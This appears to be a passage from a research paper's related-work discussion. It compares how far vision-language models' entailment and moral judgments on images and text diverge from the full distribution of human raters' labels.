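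The table doesn't separate images from text or moral questions from other questions. None of the image benchmarks described so far compares a model's moral verdicts with the full spread of raters' answers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) comes closest, but it studies entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text or picture, contradicts it, or does neither. It compares vision-language models with the full distribution of people's labels, using total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

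Every model's answers were further from people's on pictures than on text. This gap remained among matched items for which most people had chosen "neither" for the picture. The distances were largest for pictures that most people said contradicted the statement, a label that the models gave too rarely. Entailment isn't a moral question, but a moral verdict on a picture also depends on judging what the picture shows, so the Reddit results may underestimate how far models are from people on images.

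DIVE has enough ratings per picture for a similar test on harm, but Rastogi and colleagues instead used rank correlation to compare their model with each group.
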